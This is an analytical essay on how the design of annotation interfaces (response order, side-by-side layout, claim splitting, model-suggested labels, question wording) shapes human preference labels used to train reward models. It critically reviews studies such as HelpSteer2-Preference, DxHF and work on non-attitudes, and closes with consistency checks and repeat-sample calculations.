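Some interfaces stack the two options instead. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows two suggested completions this way, inside the file the programmer is working on. Tab accepts the top one, shift+tab accepts the bottom one, and anyone who wants neither keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension repeats the first line of code in the top suggestion so that both look alike, because users in pilot tests were more likely to be confused when the two looked different.

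Stacking one response above the other works for a few lines of code. Two long responses won't fit on the screen together, so the annotator has to remember the first while judging the second.

In Anthropic's interface, annotators compare responses during a live conversation, so they judge answers to their own questions. They know what they wanted, but they may also favor a response because it agrees with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the responses. Separating the two jobs would make long conversations impractical, since someone has to pick a response before the conversation can continue.

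No published experiment seems to compare all these layouts on the same chatbot responses. The available evidence covers narrower questions, such as whether people favour one position on the screen.

### Do people favour one position?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. With roughly 9,000 pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. The helpfulness scores have a similar imbalance (39.3% against 33.9%), but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because reading order could affect the scores too.

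Pairs graded "slightly better" account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. Order should matter most when two responses are close, so this is weak evidence that the annotators caused the difference. But if the second responses came from slightly stronger models, that could also show up mainly as slight preferences.

Showing the same pairs in both orders would separate the two explanations. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. The remaining cases include any changes of mind unrelated to order, so order probably decided few of the verdicts. But the pairs may have been easy to judge, and anyone who judged both versions might have remembered their first answer.

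*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a similar test, with 15 pairs shown again in reverse order, and calculates the share of pairs on which each annotator was biased. This share needs a baseline, because someone who clicks at random will pick the same position both times for about half of the pairs and look heavily biased without favouring either side. A safer measure is the number of pairs on which an annotator picks the first position both times minus the number on which she picks the second both times, which averages zero for random clicking.

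### What random order fixes

Developers usually randomize the order, as Copilot Arena does. Otherwise, a model that always appeared in the favoured position would look better than it is. With random order, each model gets the favoured position about half the time, but position still affects individual choices. Adding an *order term* $\gamma$ to the Bradley-Terry model shows how much this matters:

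$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \gamma)$$

Here A is the response in the first position. $\gamma$ is positive if people favour that position and negative if they favour the second. If order alone caused the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference, $\gamma$ would be about −0.13 for evenly matched responses. The table assumes a true reward gap of 1 and puts A in each position equally often:

| Size of the order term | A wins in the favoured position | A wins in the other position | A wins overall | Gap a reward model would learn |
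|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |

When the order of the responses is randomized, an order effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference does almost no harm. A large one adds noise, so the better response wins less often and the learned gap between the two responses shrinks.

If annotators judge each pair in both orders, a developer can work out $\gamma$ by hand. In the first row, the log-odds that A wins are 1.13 in the favoured position and 0.87 in the other. Their average is the reward gap, 1, and half their difference is the order term, 0.13. With random order and many different pairs, the developer can instead add a constant to the logistic regression that estimates the rewards. Small effects take a lot of data to detect. An order term of 0.13 moves an even split only to 53–47,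 which is within the margin of error for fewer than about 900 choices. If one model's responses always come second, no amount of data can separate the order term from the model's quality.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot responses, adds an order term to Davidson's model of ties by replacing $r_A$ with $r_A+\gamma$. On the log scale, a tie then gets half the order bonus that a win for the response in the first position gets.

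As with language model judges, annotators' opposite leanings can cancel out, so a $\gamma$ near zero doesn't rule out order effects. A separate term for each annotator would reveal them if each has judged enough pairs.

### Translations judged alone and in pairs

The most detailed comparison of layouts comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations in three settings. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two side by side and only rated which was better on a five-point scale. The same three people judged each translation in all three settings.

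| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Annotators agreed slightly more when they saw the translations side by side, but the difference was clear only for German with errors marked. The layout had a much larger effect on consistency. When two translations contained the same faulty passage, annotators working on one translation at a time marked it in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Side by side, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. This also helps to explain the ties, because marking a shared error in only one translation makes the other win when the two should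 tie.

The layout probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared on the screen together, by about 20 points for Chinese and 18 for German. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing pairs sharpened the annotators' standards in general. But the team collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023 and the paired ones in 2024, so the annotators may have just become more practised. The extra gain of about 16 to 21 points for translations that did appear together is better evidence that the layout itself improved consistency.

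Seeing a second translation also helped annotators find errors. In a sample of 50 Chinese segments, many of the accuracy errors they marked in the side-by-side layout had gone unmarked when they saw one translation at a time. A reader may not notice that a translation omits a detail until she sees another that includes it. But a translation's score didn't seem to depend much on the one shown beside it. One system's German translations averaged −0.29 beside one set of translations and −0.31 beside another.

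These segments were much shorter than most chatbot responses, and the benefit of seeing two at once may fade with length. Among the shortest third of the Chinese segments, which averaged 13 words in English, alpha was 0.22 for one at a time and 0.32 for side by side with errors marked. Among the longest third, which averaged 53 words, the figures were 0.20 and 0.17. For the longest German segments, alpha was still higher side by side when annotators marked errors (0.28 against 0.23), but not when they only chose between the two (0.16). Each group has at most 74 segments, so the pattern is uncertain, but it is consistent with longer texts being harder to match up.

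Song and colleagues didn't report how long each judgment took. They estimate that choosing between translations costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but most of that saving presumably comes from skipping the error marking.

### Splitting responses into claims

Software could help match up long texts, if that is the difficult part. In the DxHF interface, GPT-4 splits each response into *claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and mostly keeps the original wording. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the less relevant ones appear in lighter grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two responses. When annotators point at a claim, the screen highlights the matching claims and the original passages. They open this view with a button and can still read both responses in full.

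Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 people recruited online. Each person judged five pairs of responses with DxHF and five on a plain side-by-side screen, picking the more helpful response in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of Anthropic's early comparisons. Accuracy, measured as the share of choices that matched the dataset's labels, was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain rose from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded people who reported the highest level of certainty. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

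That extra time could be worthwhile. If errors are independent and the labels are right, a majority vote needs about half as many judgments to be equally reliable when each judgment is 66.3% accurate instead of 61.6%. DxHF would then save time overall whenever a plain comparison takes more than about 17 seconds.

But the labels may be wrong. Each records the choice of one crowdworker in a conversation with the model, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. So the 61.6% accuracy on the plain screen is about what one would expect when one person predicts another's taste. Random errors in the labels would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, the true gain would be 7.8 points. Shared biases are a more serious problem. If the original crowdworkers overlooked false claims, an annotator who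 used DxHF to catch one would score lower.

The study also used only ten pairs of responses. The gain was statistically significant across people (*p* = 0.03), but a different ten pairs might give a different result. The researchers had removed short responses, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed special knowledge, including recipes, so they would have excluded the egg example for all three reasons.

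In a second study, 36 people each judged three pairs with the full interface, three without the links and three without the grey shading. Accuracy was 66.7% (72 of 108 judgments) with the full interface, 65.7% (71) without the links and 63.0% (68) without the shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, but people rated the full version as the most useful.

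Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model scored either whole responses or separate claims, then chose between responses with some randomness. Scoring claims helped most when the choices were very random. However, the printed formula adds up the claim scores, although the text calls the result an average. The difference between two sums over many claims is larger than the difference between two single scores from 0 to 1, so the same amount of randomness would affect the choice less, and that alone could produce the advantage.

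DxHF works better for judging facts than for judging tone, coherence or style, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. A list of claims would show that both egg answers recommend six minutes, but not that one of them is tediously written. One participant warned that users might stop reading the text as a whole. The shading could also mislead users. If the relevance model rated B's false claim about salt as barely relevant to boiling time, the claim would appear faded.

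### Formatting, length and speed

Chat interfaces usually display headings, bold text and lists, which can make a response look better organized than it is. Public voting sites try to correct for this statistically. *RSI Arena* (2026), in which people vote on two models' answers, adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + w^\top z)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, such as length, and $w$ contains weights estimated from the votes. The ratings then predict which model would win if the answers had the same style. *VisionArena* (2024), which collects votes on answers about images, attributes the high rating of its top open model largely to style rather than capability.

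Style terms only measure correlations. Long answers may win because they contain more information, and lists may win because they are clearer than paragraphs. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to show annotators the same text with and without formatting. Wu and Aji ran a similar test in *Style Over Substance* (2023), but varied the content of the answers instead. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Shortening an answer also removes information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length on the screen.

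Scrolling might also matter. Lambert's list of known problems with preference data includes *prefix bias*, in which the beginning of a response influences the preference too much. A small window that shows only the first lines could plausibly make this worse, but that would need testing.

Chi and colleagues found that the longer programmers waited for a pair of completions, the less likely they were to accept either one, so slow pairs collect fewer votes. Their extension waits until both completions are ready before showing them, so a fast model gains no head start. It also picks fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. If a chat interface displays each response as the model writes it, annotators can start reading the faster one first, which creates another order effect. Lambert remarks that users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast,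 though this is an observation rather than an experimental result.

### Hints from a language model

DxHF points annotators to parts of the text without naming a winner, but an interface could also suggest the answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels below the quote, and some saw those labels already highlighted as answers.

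A majority of the five workers labeling each quote applied 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and 81–87% when they did. All five applied 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions also changed how common the speakers' reasons for getting vaccinated appeared to be. "Basing decisions on data" was rare without suggestions, with 4 cases, but had 19 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

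The workers agreed more because they all saw the same hint, so the higher agreement does not show that their labels were better. Using these labels to evaluate the model also makes it look better than it is. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Those workers felt more confident but did no better on the test questions. They also took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 for unassisted workers, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference.

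Suggestions did save time in a more laborious task. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced annotators to mark every opinion in restaurant reviews, along with its target, category and sentiment. The annotators took 24.2 seconds per review with a model's suggestions and 34.8 without. The study did not measure whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

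The two results may differ because of how much work an accepted suggestion replaces. In the restaurant reviews, accepting a suggestion saves the annotator from selecting several phrases and categories. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so a suggested winner can save her much time only if she reads less carefully. If she does, and the suggestion comes from a language model judge, her label may be little more than a copy of the judge's.

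A hint is less risky when it points the annotator to a sentence she can check, such as "B says that salt halves the boiling time", than when it gives only a verdict she might accept without checking, such as "A is better". Developers could measure this risk by recording her choice before and after she sees the hint, and by including some hints they know are wrong.

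## Do the labels record preferences that annotators hold?

Reward models are trained as if each label recorded a preference the annotator already held. But hints, layouts and extra questions can change the label, so some annotators may have had no firm view. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s and found several causes that need different remedies.

### Why people answer without a settled view

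In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that barely correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. An annotator gives this kind of answer, a *non-attitude*, if she has to score the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on a slider from 1 to 100, because she has no reason to prefer 70 to 85.

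The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. Preference reversals between choosing and pricing are one sign of such *constructed preferences*. An annotator who has just read three rambling answers may find A's single line about eggs refreshing, but after three friendly answers she may find it curt. Both judgments are sincere and carry some information. If she would pick A in three quarters of such situations, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent.

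Labels can look stable even when annotators satisfice, or settle for an easy answer. A tired annotator who always picks the longer response will make the same choice every time she sees a given pair.

A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. "Which response is more helpful?" lacks this property if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean quick to use and picks response A, while another takes it to mean informative and picks response B. A developer could personalize the assistant if the annotators want different things from it, but should rewrite the guidelines if they only read the word differently.

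### The same greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. In two public datasets, they looked for people who had scored similar items differently. One dataset was PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses with a slider. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

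The team used a small language model to measure how similar the prompts were, and paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. The minimum similarity was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't repeat any prompts. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

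In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, including a 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. They thought the last one reflected a real but unsettled view.

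The PluriHarms annotators were also split into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

### How much of this is real inconsistency?

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the different scores may have been correct. An appendix reports a much higher inconsistency rate, 54.9%, for a pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold. PRISM's participants scored up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, and pairing those responses could produce a pool of about this size. If so, many of these pairs contain a good answer and a worse one.

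The 44 identical pairs are better evidence, but the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so the 44 can't show how common the problem is. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, so they were likely to classify greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, as they did with all 18.

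Some of the 44 pairs may come from a single occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two responses sampled from the same model, which could be identical. Several of the prompts, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", seem to come from the middle of a conversation. Someone who gave two identical responses different scores may have felt they had to pick a winner.

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of them to get different ratings. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details 22.7 points more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. This seems reasonable, but the 15-point rule would count a difference of that size as inconsistent. Under a stricter count that allows for expected differences, 11.6% of observations were inconsistent.

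The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and in 29.2% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings for the two requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in the same direction. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app had nearly equal averages (48.2 and 49.3), but 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Those differences look more like individual noise, or wording effects that vary from person to person.

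The 15-point threshold also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's two scores. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation however careful the person is. When the team used each annotator's own standard deviation as the threshold on a larger set of PluriHarms pairs, 31.0% of the differences exceeded it. But 14.7% exceeded two standard deviations, compared with about 5% in a normal distribution. Very large differences were therefore unusually common, although this set included less similar prompts.

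### Does filtering change the verdict?

The 18.6% figure is difficult to reproduce from the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 show the effect of filtering out less consistent annotators. Drawing from a randomly chosen half would also sometimes change the verdict on prompts rated close to 50, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

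This part of the paper also measures inconsistency differently. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variance of random sets of her ratings. Suppose two annotators have the same overall variance, and one rates five prompts about child harm 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 while the other rates all five 100. The first counts as less consistent, even if she put the prompts in the right order. Li and colleagues chose prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so varied ratings within a theme may reflect careful judgment. Strict annotators also give the top rating more often, which could by itself explain why annotators with less variance gave higher ratings.

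Both datasets consist of scores, so the results may not apply to pairwise comparisons. Even a person with real preferences won't always repeat her choices. At a reward gap of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose the same response twice only 53% of the time. Random errors like these mostly mean that developers need more data, but if annotators react to wording in the same way, the reward model can learn something false.

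Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on filtered data, and they say it's an open question whether filtering would help. A fair test would compare removing inconsistent annotators' labels with removing the same number of labels at random.

### How the authors answer objections

One objection is that a better noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could handle all of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should treat the causes differently, discarding labels that contain no information and improving the question when labels depend on its wording. They add that errors biased toward lower harm ratings won't average out. This is right in principle, but their evidence for the bias comes from the questionable variance measure.

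Another objection is that the inconsistencies come from annotators who weren't paying attention. The paper says that they persist among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. It also responds to the complaint that testing for validity is too expensive, saying that repeating a small share of items costs little.

They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers rely more on answers that a program can verify, but expect preferences to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation.

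### Changing the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people with the same goal choose differently when the instructions change. The researchers taught everyone how a delivery game is scored. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short paths. They could add up the points earned on each path, or judge how good the driver's decisions were. A path that collects coins while heading away from the destination can earn more points than the other path even though the driver's decisions were worse.

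The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward each rule: displaying the relevant number beside each path, teaching people to calculate it, and changing only the question they asked. In a follow-up, they taught people the rule in one game and tested them in another.

| Change | People in each group | Shift toward points earned | Shift toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39–43 | yes | yes |
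| Training | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| New question | 9 | small | not significant |

Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people slightly more likely to choose by points earned. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the decisions without being told to. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to promote a third rule instead moved people toward judging the decisions. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they intended.

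The researchers also trained reward models on the assumption that people were following the intended rule. The changes usually improved the learned rewards, but training people to count points made the rewards worse when those people stayed in the same game.

The groups were small, with nine or ten people making all the choices in most of them, and the tests treat each choice as a separate observation. The reported *p*-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty. The researchers note that the competing rules mostly coincide when people judge a single chatbot response, so they expect their method to be more useful for longer tasks.

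### One screen or several?

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the design of the screen affects the models trained on the labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained BERT language models on the labels from each version and tested them on new tweets with labels from all five. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

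| Version of the task | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
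| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

People used both labels least when the options appeared on the same screen. They may have settled for ticking one box when both applied, or focused too much on the difference between the two categories. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and regret not including a version with the buttons in reverse order. Interfaces that ask annotators to tick every fault in a response could also record too few.

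The single-screen design also affected the trained models. For offensive language, models trained on its labels agreed with those from the other versions at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen models were also 2 to 3 points less accurate, but this doesn't prove that their training labels were worse, because four fifths of the test labels came from the other designs. Models didn't generally do better when tested on labels from the version they were trained on.

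The order of the questions had a smaller and less regular effect. On alternating screens, the share of hate speech labels was 29.6% when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 5.93 for this difference, but a simple calculation from the percentages gives only about 2. The effect was larger in an earlier experiment they cite, by Beck and colleagues in 2022, where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

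None of the five versions was clearly best. Kern and colleagues suggest using several designs in the same project, so that a model doesn't learn the quirks of a single design. If the dataset records which version each annotator used, researchers should also be able to see how the design affected the labels.

### Checks to build into a task

The simplest check is to show an annotator the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

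When annotators repeat comparisons, the order of the two responses should be swapped in some repeats and kept in others. People change some answers even when the order stays the same, so only the additional changes in the swapped pairs suggest an effect of position.

Rewording a question tests whether annotators respond to its substance. The new version must keep the same meaning, so "Is this response accurate?" can't become "Is this response accurate and complete?" A developer can give each version to a different random group of annotators without buying more labels. This shows whether the wording changes the average answer, but the same people have to see both versions to show whether it changes individuals' answers.

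Some items should also go to several annotators. If people usually repeat their own choices but often disagree with each other, random error isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Suppose every annotator picks the response she prefers 90% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake. She will repeat her own choice 82% of the time, and two annotators with the same preferences will also agree 82% of the time. If they agree on only 60% of pairs, they probably have different tastes or understand the question differently. Interviews can help show which.

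Checks for consistency and agreement can miss an annotator who always picks the longer response, because she is consistent and may agree with others who do the same. A developer can detect this habit by including pairs in which the longer response contains an obvious error.

### How many repeats are enough?

Each repeated comparison either matches the annotator's first choice or doesn't. If her true match rate is $p$, the number of repeats needed to estimate it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is approximately

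$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{0.10^2}$$

| True match rate | Repeats needed for ±10 points | Margin of error with 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | ±22 points |
| 70% | 81 | ±20 points |
| 80% | 62 | ±18 points |
| 90% | 35 | ±13 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15–20 repeats per annotator are enough for a reliable estimate. That is too few repeats to rank annotators or weight their labels by consistency, since someone who matches on 16 of 20 could easily have a true match rate of 65% or 90%. Twenty repeats are enough to catch random clicking, though, because someone who guesses would match on 16 or more less than 1% of the time.

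If 5% of items are repeats, an annotator would need to judge about 1,240 items to produce 62 of them. Many crowdworkers judge far fewer, and Kern and colleagues gave each person at most 50 tweets. A developer could still pool three repeats from each of 100 annotators to estimate a group's average match rate of 80% to within about 5 points, but would learn almost nothing about any one person.

A fair comparison of annotators also needs repeated pairs of equal difficulty. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly repeats her choice 61% of the time at a reward gap of 1 and 91% of the time at a gap of 3. If one annotator gets close pairs and another gets easy ones, the first will look less reliable even if both judge equally well.
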